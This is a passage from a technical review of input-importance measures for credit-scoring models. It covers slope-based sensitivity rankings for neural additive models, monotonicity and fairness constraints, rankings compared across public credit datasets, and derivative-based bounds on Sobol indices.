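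Ripples like this are a realistic worry for neural additive models. Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks tend to learn curves that are too smooth, so they designed a hidden unit, called ExU, that can produce sharp jumps. On intensive-care patient data, models with ExU units learned much jumpier curves than models with standard units but were about equally accurate. A sensitivity ranking could differ considerably between two such models, while a ranking by height would probably change much less. Agarwal and colleagues also average the curves of many networks, which smooths out much of the jaggedness, so the averaged curve is the better one for measuring slopes.

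The opposite problem arises when a curve consists of steps. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model for FICO's home-equity data that assigns points for falling below certain thresholds. For one input, an outside estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, the model adds 0.782 points below 64, 0.748 below 71, 0.595 below 76 and 0.768 below 81, and subtracts 1.094 from everyone who has an estimate. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets 1.799 points, while one with an estimate of 72 is below only two and gets 0.269. The input has a large effect, but the slope of its curve is zero for almost every applicant. If every input has a curve like this, the importance formula divides zero by zero.

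Van Ness and Udell's recent neural package also produces curves with steps. It sorts each input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of training cases, with a separate bin for missing values. The network learns a set of numbers for each bin and blends it with those of neighbouring bins. Every value within a bin gets the same result, so the slope is again zero except at the boundaries, though the blending can make the curve look smooth on a plot. An analyst would have to use the differences between neighbouring bins or the mean absolute contribution, which the package reports. The package also trains several models on different splits of the data and shows how much the score varies between them.

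Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* that slopes depend on an input's units, while the mean absolute contribution does not. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes its curve 1,000 times steeper but leaves the heights unchanged. The mean absolute contribution does depend on where each curve's zero is, so the curves need centring first. Otherwise, adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from the intercept b could make that input look like the most important in the model, even though every prediction and slope stays the same.

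Both measures take little compute for an additive model, and a disagreement between them can reveal the shape of the curve or a problem with the input's unit. A high slope with a low height suggests a jagged curve or an input with a very coarse unit, such as income in millions of dollars. A low slope with a large height suggests steps, or a curve that is flat where most applicants are and steep between those regions.

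Bosschieter and colleagues also extend the height measure to groups of inputs, such as all the inputs that record late payments. They add up the group's contributions for each person before taking the absolute value:

I_G = (1/n) × Σ_i |Σ_(j in G) f_j(x_j^i)|

The importance of a group of inputs can't exceed the sum of their separate importances, but it can be much smaller. In one simulation, the outcome was 1 whenever x exceeded z, and z was x plus a small random amount. The model learned a rising curve for x and a falling one for z, which nearly cancelled for most cases, so the pair had less importance than either input alone. A lender can choose the groups after training, without refitting the model.

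### Inputs that interact

Many additive models allow some pairs of inputs to interact, by adding terms such as f_jk(x_j, x_k). The slope for x_j then has two parts:

∂z/∂x_j = f_j'(x_j) + ∂f_jk(x_j, x_k)/∂x_j

If the model includes an interaction between x_j and x_k, the sensitivity to x_j depends on both inputs but not on any others. An analyst can read it from a surface or a small table, but not from a single curve.

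Van Ness and Udell warn that f_j no longer represents the whole contribution of x_j in such a model. The effect can also be divided between the terms in more than one way. Let u again be the share of the limit in use and d the number of late payments. One model might have the terms u and 0.4ud, and another the terms 3u and 0.4ud − 2u. Both pairs add up to u + 0.4ud, so the predictions are the same, but the utilisation curve is three times as high in the second model, which makes its mean absolute contribution three times as large. The sensitivity measure has the advantage of being the same for both models, because the slope for u is 1 + 0.4d in each.

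Software for additive models resolves the ambiguity in two ways. Van Ness and Udell's package fits the one-input curves first, freezes them, and then fits the interactions. Bosschieter and colleagues use tree-based models that fit everything and then "purify" the result, moving whatever a single input can explain back into that input's curve.

Chen and Ye (2022), in *Generalized Gloves of Neural Additive Models*, try to find the fewest interactions needed to model a dataset. They start with a linear or logistic regression and move inputs one at a time into a neural network, stopping when the model is about as accurate as a fully connected network. They then test each pair of the moved inputs by fitting the sum of two networks, one without the first input and the other without the second. If this sum is as accurate as a single network with all the inputs, the model doesn't need an interaction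 between that pair.

The clearest example uses 7,027 Polish companies, of which 271 went bankrupt. Of 34 financial ratios, only three needed curves, and only two of these needed to interact: operating profit relative to financial expenses, and operating expenses relative to total liabilities. Modeling the two separately lowered the AUC from 91.3% to 88.1%. In the fitted model, higher operating expenses relative to liabilities raise the risk of bankruptcy for all but the tenth of companies with the highest operating profit relative to financial expenses, for which they reduce it. Squaring the slopes would hide this reversal, so an analyst would need to plot the slopes or the surface to find it.

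The same example shows how derivatives can fail. Chen and Ye also used second derivatives, which measure how the slope for one input changes with another, to look for interactions. They squared these and added them up over the dataset, much as the sensitivity measure does with slopes. The interaction between the two ratios was barely noticeable in the results. They blame how unevenly the profit ratio is spread, since it is below 10 for about three-quarters of companies but reaches 2,040,800. They therefore prefer to compare fitted models, although this takes longer.

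### Fairness constraints as conditions on slopes

The slopes that rank the inputs can also show whether a model breaks rules that a lender wants it to follow. Individual monotonicity requires that more late payments never reduce the estimated risk. In an additive model this means

f_j'(x) ≥ 0 for every x

The importance ranking can't reveal a monotonicity violation, because squaring removes the sign of the sensitivity. If a late-payment curve wrongly falls at high values, the fall raises that input's importance. It therefore makes sense to check the signs before computing a ranking.

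Pairwise monotonicity requires one input to count for at least as much as another. Chen and Ye's 2022 definition starts with a borrower who has the same number x of serious delays, u, and mild delays, v. Adding c serious delays must raise the risk by at least as much as adding c mild ones:

f_u(x + c) − f_u(x) ≥ f_v(x + c) − f_v(x)

For this to hold for every x and every c, the serious curve must be at least as steep as the mild one at each value:

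f_u'(x) ≥ f_v'(x) for every x

The choice of scale can change the importance ranking, but both conditions stay the same. Switching to probabilities multiplies an applicant's two slopes by the same positive number, p(1 − p), which can't change a sign or reverse an inequality.

The pairwise constraint can also determine part of the ranking. Suppose 90-day delays are rarer than 30-day delays, meaning that fewer borrowers have at least one, at least two, and so on. Suppose too that the 90-day curve flattens as the count rises. More borrowers are then on the steep early part of the 90-day curve, which is already steeper than the 30-day curve at every count. On the log-odds scale, 90-day delays must therefore be at least as important as 30-day delays. When a constrained model ranks them in this order, as Chen and Ye's does, that ranking is weak evidence that the sensitivity measure works.

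A stricter rule would require one more serious delay to add at least as much risk as one more mild delay, however many of each the borrower already has. Chen and Ye (2023) call this strong pairwise monotonicity and the earlier condition weak pairwise monotonicity. They consider the weak version appropriate for comparing recent events with older ones, since it isn't obvious whether five recent credit inquiries are worse than two recent and three old ones. They want the strong version for severity, because a 90-day delay is worse than a 30-day delay whatever else the borrower has done.

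An additive model usually can't satisfy the strong version. It would need every slope of f_u to be at least as large as every slope of f_v. If the serious curve levels off anywhere, its slope there is 0, so the mild curve can't rise at all and mild delays have no effect. Late-payment curves do tend to level off. Chen and Ye's model for the Give Me Some Credit data, trained with the weak constraint, has these values on the log-odds scale:

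| Number of delays | 30–59 days | 60–89 days | 90 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Each step is at least as large as the step to its left, so the weak condition holds. But suppose one borrower has one delay of each kind, and another has no short delay, two medium delays and one long one. The delays add 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9 to the first borrower's log-odds of default and 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4 to the second's. The model therefore gives the second borrower about 39% lower odds of default, even though that borrower paid later. A borrower who knew this would have a reason to let a 30-day delay run past 60 days.

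Chen and Ye fix this by giving the three counts one shared network, while the other inputs keep separate curves. Their model then gives the two borrowers 3.1 and 3.2, which is the right order. The effect of a short delay now depends on the borrower's other delays. A first 30-to-59-day delay adds 1.7 to the log-odds for a borrower with no other delays, 0.5 if the borrower already has one 90-day delay, and 0.3 if there are already two. The sensitivity importance of short delays therefore depends on how often they occur together with long ones, which separate plots of the three counts would not show.

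For yes-or-no inputs, the strong and weak conditions are the same, because each input can change only once. An additive model can then satisfy both by giving the more serious input the larger weight.

### Training a monotonic neural additive model

A neural network doesn't satisfy these conditions by itself, since it follows whatever pattern is in the data. Chen and Ye's monotonic neural additive model adds penalties to the training objective, so that the training procedure minimises

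prediction loss + λh_1 + ηh_2

with

h_1 = Σ max(0, −f_j'(x))²

h_2 = Σ max(0, f_v'(x) − f_u'(x))²

The first sum covers all the inputs that need individual monotonicity, and the second covers all the pairs. In both, x runs over a grid of evenly spaced values that covers each input's whole range, because a penalty computed only at real applicants' values could miss violations where there is little data, such as at high numbers of late payments. A slope of −0.2 at one grid point adds 0.04 to h_1, while a slope of +0.2 adds nothing. λ and η set how heavily violations count relative to a worse fit.

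Training then goes as follows:

1. Set λ and η to 0 and train an ordinary neural additive model.
2. Compute h_1 and h_2.
3. Increase λ if h_1 is above 0, increase η if h_2 is above 0, and train again.
4. Repeat until both penalties are 0.

Chen and Ye describe this procedure in their text, but their printed algorithm differs. It continues training while min(h_1, h_2) > 0, so it stops as soon as either penalty reaches 0. If every late-payment curve rises but the 30-day curve is steeper than the 60-day one, h_1 is 0, h_2 is positive and training ends with the unfairness still in place. The test should use the maximum. The 2023 paper repeats the test with three penalties. The published curves satisfy both conditions, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version, but anyone who implements the algorithm as printed would reproduce it.

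During training, Chen and Ye replace max(0, ·) with max(ε, ·), where ε is 0.00001. Taken literally, this makes the penalty constant for any slope above −ε. Training would then do nothing to correct a violation such as a slope of −0.000005, however large λ becomes. A penalty of max(0, ε − f_j'(x))² would instead push every slope to at least ε, leaving a small safety margin.

The additive structure makes checking a grid of values practical. With nine inputs and 100 values for each, an additive model needs 900 slopes for the individual conditions, while a fully connected network would need a check at each of the 10^18 combinations of values. Chen and Ye report that training takes about as much computation as for an ordinary neural additive model, with similar accuracy. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) applies the same conditions and penalties to data from criminology, education,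 health care and finance.

A grid check doesn't prove that a curve is monotonic, because the curve may fall between grid points. If the points are a distance h apart and the slope is 0.2 + cos(2πx/h), the slope is 1.2 at every grid point but −0.8 halfway between them, and the penalty is exactly 0. The method that Chen and Ye adapted, from *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), includes a step that can prove monotonicity. A ReLU network is made up of flat pieces, so the search for a violation becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem that combines on-off choices with ordinary numbers. A solver either finds two inputs that the network puts in the wrong order or proves that none exist. Chen and Ye drop this step because, they argue, the sum over the grid converges as the grid gets finer. This is true in the limit, but any grid used in practice still leaves gaps where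 the curve could fall. Their 2023 paper acknowledges that certification "is not yet available" for the three types of monotonicity.

For small networks the gap is easy to close. Chen and Ye give each input a single layer of two logistic units, so each curve has the form

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1 x + c_1) + a_2 σ(w_2 x + c_2)

plus a constant, where σ is the logistic function. The slope of such a curve can't change faster than K = 0.097 × (|a_1| w_1² + |a_2| w_2²) per unit of x. No value is more than h/2 from a grid point, so the slope is never lower than the smallest slope on the grid minus Kh/2. If a_1 and a_2 are 1, w_1 and w_2 are 5 and the grid spacing is 0.01, then K is 4.85 and slopes of at least 0.025 on the grid prove that the whole curve rises. A curve with a flat stretch would fail this test even if it never falls, so it would need an exact method.

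An exact check is even simpler for counts, because they are whole numbers. With Chen and Ye's cap of eight, each curve needs checking at only nine values. Eight comparisons between neighbouring values are enough to check individual monotonicity, and eight comparisons between the steps of two curves are enough to check weak pairwise monotonicity. With the same cap, the shared network for all three counts has 729 possible input combinations, few enough for a lender to check every one.

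## What sensitivity rankings showed on two public credit datasets

Horel and colleagues ranked the inputs of a neural network trained on the Taiwan card data. Chen and Ye later ranked the inputs of monotonic neural additive models for both the Taiwan and the Give Me Some Credit data. In a third study, Chen and colleagues used the same formula to find where a neural network and a logistic regression disagree. Late payments lead in all three studies, but the two Taiwan rankings have little in common below first place. The Give Me Some Credit ranking leaves out card utilisation, the most important input in recent scorecards for the same data.

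### How accurate the models were

Chen and Ye trained four types of model on three-quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The error rate is the share of borrowers for whom the model wrongly predicts default or repayment, with a cut-off at a 50% probability of default.

| Model | Taiwan: AUC | Taiwan: error rate | Give Me Some Credit: AUC | Give Me Some Credit: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
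| Logistic regression | 73.6% | 18.6% | 77.9% | 6.5% |
| Fully connected network | 78.9% | 17.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| NAM | 78.9% | 17.4% | 80.0% | 6.6% |
| Monotonic NAM | 79.2% | 17.2% | 80.0% | 6.6% |

The error rates for Give Me Some Credit are of almost no use to a lender, because predicting that nobody will default would be wrong for only 6.9% of the test borrowers. On the Taiwan data, the differences between the models are easier to see among the defaulters. Logistic regression identified 368 of the 1,623 defaulters in the test set, the NAM identified 580, and the fully connected network identified 593.

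The monotonic NAM lost no accuracy on either dataset. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how monotonicity constraints affect the accuracy of gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Koklev trained two versions of each model on the same borrowers, one with the constraints and one without. The constraints lowered the AUC by 0.1% to 0.2% of its value on Give Me Some Credit and by 0.8% to 1.2% on the Taiwan data.

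The Taiwan figure probably overstates how much sensible constraints reduce performance. Koklev required predicted risk to rise with the credit limit as well as with the repayment codes, but Taiwanese card holders with higher limits default less often. Chen and Ye's gain of 0.3 points on the same data could easily be chance, since Koklev's 95% intervals extend about half a percent on either side of each estimate, even though Koklev used a larger test set.

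### The Taiwan ranking below first place

Horel and colleagues trained their network on 25,000 card holders and kept 5,000 for testing. Its 64 hidden units use tanh, and a penalty during training pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. The five inputs with the highest sensitivity importance were, in order:

1. the repayment status in September (PAY_0)
2. the amount paid in September (PAY_AMT1)
3. the credit limit (LIMIT_BAL)
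4. the amount paid in August (PAY_AMT2)
5. the repayment status in July (PAY_3)

They compared this ranking with one from LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs for similar inputs. LIME doesn't produce a global ranking, so they counted how often it selected each input across all the card holders. Its top five were the September status, the credit limit, the September payment, the August payment and age. Four of these were also in the sensitivity ranking's top five, but this is weak confirmation because both methods approximate the same network with a linear model near each card holder. They should therefore largely agree even if the network has learned something false about borrowers.

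The difference in speed was much larger. LIME took six hours for the 25,000 card holders, against half a second for the sensitivity calculation.

A comparison with separately trained models is more informative. Horel and colleagues fitted a four-level decision tree and ranked its inputs by how well their splits separated defaulters from other cardholders. The September status, the August payment and the credit limit ranked highest. They also fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and judged its leading inputs to be consistent with the network's.

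In Chen and Ye's monotonic NAM, four of the 19 inputs make up 90% of the sensitivity importance, compared with eight to ten inputs in the 2018 network. All four are repayment statuses: September, July, April and June, in that order. September's status ranks first in both models and July's ranks high in both, but the NAM's top four don't include the payments or the credit limit.

The rankings may differ because the 2018 network allows interactions, has no monotonicity constraints, and includes sex, education, marital status and age, which Chen and Ye left out. The six repayment statuses are also closely related, so a model can shift weight from one month to another without losing much accuracy. That may be why April made the NAM's top four and August did not, since the oldest month's status seems unlikely to be more informative about a borrower than the second most recent.

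The rankings could also depend on how the inputs were scaled, which neither team reports. Horel and colleagues must have rescaled the payments, because otherwise their result would mean that one more New Taiwan dollar, worth about three US cents, affects the output nearly as much as one more month of delay. Dividing every input by its range instead of its standard deviation would multiply the importance of the September payment relative to the September status by about six.

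More recent studies of the same data don't settle the order. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models that differed only in their random seeds. They used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs, and ranked each input by the sum of its absolute contributions over all card holders. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models, and a two-month payment delay in September came second in 93.

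The credit limit leads partly because of how Lin and Wang prepared the data. They turned each repayment code into a separate yes-or-no input, which split the importance of the September status among 11 columns but left the credit limit as a single column. Their ranking was stable at the top and bottom but not in the middle, where the column for revolving credit in August ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st.

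*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2018 paper, used the same data. It averaged the predictions of 100 XGBoost models, then replaced one input at a time with a reference value. The reference value was the training average for a numeric input and, for a categorical input, the most common value other than the card holder's own. *AICO* ranked the inputs by the median increase in prediction error across 7,500 test card holders. The six repayment statuses came first, in order from September back to April. Marital status, sex and age came next, with much smaller increases.

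| Model | Measure | Leading inputs, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, 2018 | Sensitivity | September status, September payment, credit limit, August payment, July status |
| Same network | LIME count | September status, credit limit, September payment, August payment, age |
| Decision tree, 2018 | Separation achieved by splits | September status, August payment, credit limit |
| Monotonic NAM, 2022 | Sensitivity | September, July, April and June status |
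| XGBoost with separate repayment codes, 2025 | SHAP | Credit limit, two-month delay in September, September bill, September payment, August payment |
| XGBoost, 2025 | Median error added by replacing the input | September, August, July, June, May and April status |

In the last of these studies, the credit limit and all the payment amounts were not statistically significant, although between them they hold three of the top five places in the 2018 ranking. This is weaker evidence against the older ranking than it looks. The average September payment was 5,664 New Taiwan dollars, but three-quarters of card holders paid 5,006 or less, and 78% did not default, so more than half must have paid less than the average and not defaulted.

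If a model treats larger payments as safer, replacing a below-average payment with the average lowers the borrower's estimated risk, which makes the prediction more accurate if the borrower did not default. When most borrowers fit this description, the median change in error is negative, however much the payment matters for everyone else. Giesecke and colleagues found a negative median for the September payment.

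### Dropping the low-ranked inputs

Horel and colleagues also used their ranking to choose inputs. They kept those that made up 90% of the importance, around 10 of the 23 according to the text but eight according to a chart caption. They trained a network on these inputs 30 times and the original network, with all the inputs, another 30 times. The average error on the 5,000 test card holders was 18.47% with the selected inputs and 18.66% with all of them. They conclude that the other inputs add no significant predictive power.

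The difference is larger than the variation between runs, which was below a tenth of a percentage point. But the smaller network also had 32 hidden units instead of 64 and no penalty on its weights, and either change could have lowered the error or hidden a loss from the missing inputs. The researchers also didn't compare it with a network that used ten randomly chosen inputs, or with one that lacked the top-ranked inputs.

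The error rate is also a poor test because a rule using only the September payment status does about as well as either network. In the full dataset, 3,130 card holders were at least two months late in September, and 2,177 of them defaulted. The rule predicts default for these people and repayment for everyone else, and it is wrong for 18.0% of the 30,000 card holders. Almost any selection of inputs that included the September status could therefore have passed the test. The AUC would have been a better measure because it also depends on how the model ranks the other 26,870 people.

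### The jump at a two-month delay

The importance of the September status comes mainly from a short stretch of its range. These are the actual default rates at each delay:

| September status | Card holders | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit (0) | 14,737 | 13% |
| One month late | 3,688 | 34% |
| Two months late | 2,667 | 69% |
| Three months late | 322 | 76% |
| Four months late | 76 | 68% |
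| Five or more months late | 65 | 57% |

Chen and Ye call the fall from three months to four misleading. They suggest that debt collectors may have recovered some of the older debts, or that people with bad records were less likely to have a card. Chance is a simpler explanation, because with only 76 people in the four-month group, the seven-point difference is little more than its standard error of about six.

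The unconstrained NAM's September curve nevertheless falls above two months, and its July and May curves fall more steeply. A borrower could therefore lower the estimated risk by paying even later. The constraints remove these declines, but the monotonic NAM's September curve stays almost flat above two months.

Chen and Ye describe the flat stretch as "undoubtedly incorrect in practice", though harmless if the lender already treats a two-month delay as a strong warning. But the flat stretch fits the data well. Of the 463 card holders who were three or more months late, 72% defaulted, compared with 69% of those two months late. A lender may have good reasons to want the curve to keep rising, but those reasons would have to come from outside this dataset.

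Because of the flat stretch, sensitivity to the September status is close to zero for about a tenth of card holders, who are also the riskiest. Another 77% have the codes −2, −1 or 0, and Chen and Ye are unsure how to order these codes by risk. Most of the slopes that put this input first therefore come from a part of the scale where a one-unit step has no clear meaning.

Chen and colleagues examined the same jump in a different way. They trained the second of their two networks, the Difference Net, to recognise cases where the first is right and a logistic regression is wrong. It flagged 2.3% of the test set, or about 170 people. Among them, the regression was wrong 63.8% of the time and the first network 34.5%. The two figures add up to nearly 100% because the models make opposite predictions for almost everyone in this group.

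The network predicted default for every flagged card holder, and 92.7% of them were exactly two months late in September. A logistic regression has to fit one straight line through all the repayment codes, so it underestimates the jump between one month and two, which the network can fit. The network was right for about 65% of the flagged group, close to the 69% default rate among everyone who was two months late. For these people, it seems to have learned little more than the simple rule above.

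The default rates in the table differ by only 35 points between one and two months late. This supports the view that the 64.5-point change Chen and colleagues found between the same two codes describes the Difference Net and not the probability of default. A lender should not use the 64.5-point figure to tell a borrower how much paying a month earlier would have helped.

### Late payments and utilisation on Give Me Some Credit

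On the second dataset, four of the nine inputs in Chen and Ye's monotonic NAM make up 90% of the importance. Delays of 90 days or more rank first, followed by delays of 60 to 89 days, delays of 30 to 59 days and the number of dependents. Chen and Ye take the order of the three delays as a sign that the sensitivity method is useful, although their pairwise constraints nearly force that order.

The unconstrained NAM gave delays of 30 to 59 days more weight than delays of 60 to 89 days. Adding the constraints reversed the order and left the AUC at 80.0%. In these models, the data alone were not enough to establish which kind of delay is worse.

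Better evidence comes from *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), a paper about which scoring models count as AI under EU law. It presents two scorecards for Give Me Some Credit, one with bins and inputs chosen by an algorithm and one with both chosen by hand. The risk must rise with each type of payment delay, but no rule governs how the types compare with one another.

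On the first card, going from no delays of 30 to 59 days to one lowers the score by 21 points. Any delay of 60 to 89 days lowers it by 27 points, and any of 90 days or more lowers it by 42. Since every 20 points lost doubles the odds of default, these losses multiply the odds by about 2.1, 2.5 and 4.3. The last two figures are slightly too high for a single delay, because the card puts borrowers with one long delay in the same bin as those with several. The losses still rise with the length of the delay, which is the order Chen and Ye imposed.

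The ranking changes again when inputs are ordered by their range of points. Two or more delays of 30 to 59 days lower the score by 36 points in total, so this input has a wider range than delays of 60 to 89 days.

Chen and colleagues also found the order 90 days, 60 to 89 days, 30 to 59 days, without any pairwise constraints. This does not necessarily provide independent confirmation of Chen and Ye's ranking, because it is a ranking for the Difference Net, which flagged 1.4% of the test borrowers. An input can be important to the Difference Net because logistic regression handles it badly, even if it has only a modest effect on the probability of default.

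Chen and colleagues attribute this to the regression adding the same amount for every late payment, when the first few matter most. Data preparation may also have contributed. They mention no cap on the late-payment counts, and a few extreme counts can pull a straight line far from the pattern among ordinary borrowers. Their logistic regression had an AUC of 69.4%, compared with 77.9% for the one that Chen and Ye trained after capping the counts at eight.

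They write that the three delays together explain 80% of the variance. The figure is the delays' share of the summed root mean square slopes, which can differ greatly from their share of the variance. Suppose a model has ten independent inputs with straight-line effects. Three have equal slopes that make up 80% of the total, and the other seven share the rest equally. If all ten inputs have the same standard deviation, the three account for 97% of the variance in the output. If the three have a standard deviation only a fifth as large as the others, they account for 60%.

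Most surprisingly, utilisation is absent from Chen and Ye's ranking. On the 2026 scorecard, a borrower gains 27 points for using at most 4.3% of the available credit and loses 28 for using about 99% or more. This 55-point range is the widest of any input, and utilisation has a 53-point range on the handmade card. Zhang and colleagues also found that utilisation was the strongest input on its own, and that the number of dependents, which ranks fourth in the NAM, was a weak one.

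Units alone can't explain why utilisation is missing. On the scorecard, going from 0% to 100% utilisation changes the log-odds by about 1.9, compared with 1.5 for having any 90-day delay. A model that had learned this effect would be highly sensitive to utilisation on its original scale, where 1 means 100%. Dividing the input by its range or standard deviation would make the sensitivity even higher, because both are very large.

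It seems more likely that Chen and Ye's model never learned the effect. Recorded values reach 50,708, so the usual rescaling would squeeze nearly everyone into a tiny interval, where a network with two hidden units would have trouble fitting a curve. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, since the two scorecards, which bin utilisation, have AUCs of 85.2% and 85.0%, about five points higher than the NAM's. The comparison is not exact, because the scorecards include borrowers with missing incomes.

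If this explanation is right, the sensitivity measure correctly showed that the model made little use of utilisation. A lender who read the ranking as a description of borrowers would be misled, but a validator could use it to find the fault.

Studies of other loan data also tend to agree more about the leading inputs than about the rest. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025), the number of delinquent credit lines came first in all five models that the researchers ranked, and the number of serious negative credit reports came second in three.

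Schwartz and colleagues compared a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a tree-based additive model on data from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. The FICO score and the loan amount were the top two features in all three, but only the additive model ranked the loan amount first. Each model had its own importance measure, so the reversal could come from the model or from the measure.

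## Sensitivity compared with variance and lost accuracy, and tested for significance

Ranking inputs by their slopes may give a different order from ranking them by how much of the output's variation they cause, or by how much accuracy a lender would lose without them. This is one reason why the Taiwan rankings disagree. An inequality implies that an input with very small slopes can't cause much variation, although one with large slopes may not cause much either. None of the rankings establishes whether a weak input has any real effect, so several researchers have built statistical tests on the slopes.

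### Variance, shuffling and retraining

To find the total-effect variance of an input, an analyst fixes all the other inputs at one applicant's values, lets the chosen input vary over its whole distribution and takes the variance of the output. The average over all applicants is

V_j = E[ Var( f(X) | every input except x_j ) ]

The total Sobol index is V_j divided by the total variance of the output. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) write in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* that researchers in various fields regard variance-based measures like this one as the gold standard. In an additive model with independent inputs, V_j is the variance of the curve f_j, so the 4% and 96% in the bankruptcy example were total Sobol indices.

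The first-order index measures only what an input explains by itself, while the total index also includes its interactions with other inputs. Suppose the output is x_1 times x_2, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Knowing x_1 alone doesn't change the expected output, so its first-order index is 0. Its total index is 1, because all the variation in the output comes from the interaction between x_1 and x_2.

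Two other measures reflect an input's predictive value. Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error after shuffling that input's values, and leave-one-out loss is the rise after retraining the model without it.

| Measure | Question | Needs repayment records? | Needs retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared slope | How strongly does the output respond to a small change in the input? | No | No |
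| Total-effect variance | How much would the output still vary if only this input were unknown? | No | No |
| Permutation importance | How much does this model's accuracy depend on the input? | Yes | No |
| Leave-one-out loss | How much accuracy would a lender lose by no longer collecting the input? | Yes | Yes |

If the model is correct, the inputs are independent and accuracy is measured by squared error, leave-one-out loss equals V_j and permutation importance equals 2V_j. Without x_j, the best prediction is the average output over the possible values of x_j, and the extra squared error is the variance around that average. After shuffling, the model uses another applicant's value of x_j. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, which explains the factor of two. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) give the same relation in *Derivative based global sensitivity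 measures*, where V_j is half the mean squared change in the output when x_j is redrawn.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, these identities hold for the squared error of the predicted probability, so V_j has to be on the probability scale. They don't hold for the AUC.

The measures differ when the model is wrong, as in the earlier case of a link that appeared only by chance in the training sample. On new borrowers, shuffling such an input does not raise the error, because the shuffled values predict no worse than the true ones. Retraining without the input lowers the squared error by the variance of the false curve fitted to it, so the leave-one-out loss is negative.

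### The Poincaré inequality

A curve can't vary much if its slope is small almost everywhere. The Poincaré inequality makes this precise for a smooth curve g of one input x:

Var(g(x)) ≤ C × E[g'(x)²]

The constant C depends only on the input's distribution. It is σ² for a normal input with standard deviation σ, so it is 1 for a standard normal input. For an input uniformly distributed between a and b, it is (b − a)²/π², which is about 0.41 for the range −1 to 1.

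To extend this to a model with many independent inputs, fix all of them except x_j at one applicant's values. The output is then a curve of x_j alone, and the inequality applies to it. Averaging both sides over applicants gives

V_j ≤ C × E[(∂f/∂x_j)²]

The average on the right is the quantity under the square root in the sensitivity formula. In the model with log-odds −3 + 0.6d + 2u², with u spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared slope for u is 5.33. The bound on the variance of 2u² is 5.33/π², or 0.54, and the actual variance is 0.36.

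Engineers call the mean squared slope a derivative-based global sensitivity measure, or DGSM. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, Sobol and Kucherenko published a proof of the bound for uniform and normal inputs in 2009. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended it to a much wider class of continuous distributions. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, showed how to compute the best possible constant for inputs confined to an interval. Horel and Giesecke's statistic is the same quantity, but they don't mention this work in their literature review.

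In practice, the bound is used for screening, which means finding inputs that an analyst can safely ignore. Roustant and colleagues suggest a possible cut-off of 5% of the output's variance. If C times the mean squared slope is below 5% of the variance, the input's total Sobol index must also be below 5%. If that product is above 5% of the variance, the input may still be unimportant.

Kucherenko and Iooss illustrate both cases with a standard test function, a product of eight V-shaped factors, some much flatter than others.

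| Input | Total Sobol index | Upper bound from slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 382.8% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 117.8% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 1.05% | 5.09% |
| 5 to 8, each | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The bound rules out inputs 5 to 8. It does not rule out inputs 3 and 4, although their indices are below 5%, and for inputs 1 and 2 it exceeds 100%, the maximum for any index. The bounds still rank the inputs in the same order as the indices, because for this function every bound is 4.9 times the index. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings can be very different for highly nonlinear models.

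An input can have a large mean squared slope but contribute little variance, because a curve can rise and fall many times within a narrow range. The earlier ripple, 0.1 × sin(20πx), has a mean squared slope of 19.7 on an input between 0 and 1, so the bound on its variance is 2.0, but its actual variance is 0.005. Re-expressing an input can also inflate its slopes. Roustant and colleagues take the sum of two standard normal inputs, for which the bound is exact, and replace each input with its percentile. The output and its variance stay the same, but the mean squared slope becomes infinite, because near the ends of the distribution a tiny change in percentile corresponds to a huge change in the original value.

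A small share in a sensitivity ranking isn't enough to rule out an input either. The slope has to be small compared with the variation in the output, not just with the other slopes. Suppose a model adds the ripple above for input A and the straight line 0.4x for input B, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. A has 92% of the sensitivity importance and B has 8%, yet B accounts for 73% of the variance. A lender who kept only the inputs making up 90% of the importance, as Horel and colleagues did in 2018, would keep A and drop B.

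Slopes can also show that an input does matter. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, prove a lower bound for normal inputs:

σ² × (mean slope)² ≤ V_j

Here the slopes keep their signs. Kucherenko and Iooss give a weaker version for inputs whose mean isn't zero, but it seems unnecessary, since subtracting the mean from an input changes neither the slopes nor the variance. The mean slope and the root mean square slope, both reported by the NeuralSens package, therefore give lower and upper bounds on V_j. For the term sin X2 in the 2018 simulation, these slopes are 0.61 and 0.75, so the variance must be between 0.37 and 0.57, and it is 0.43. For cos X1, the mean slope is 0, so the lower bound is 0 and gives no information.

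### Where the bound fails

The inequality holds only if the input's distribution has no gaps. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input that is always between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A curve can be flat on both intervals but rise between them, so its values vary even though its slope is zero wherever there is data. No constant C makes the inequality true for such a curve.

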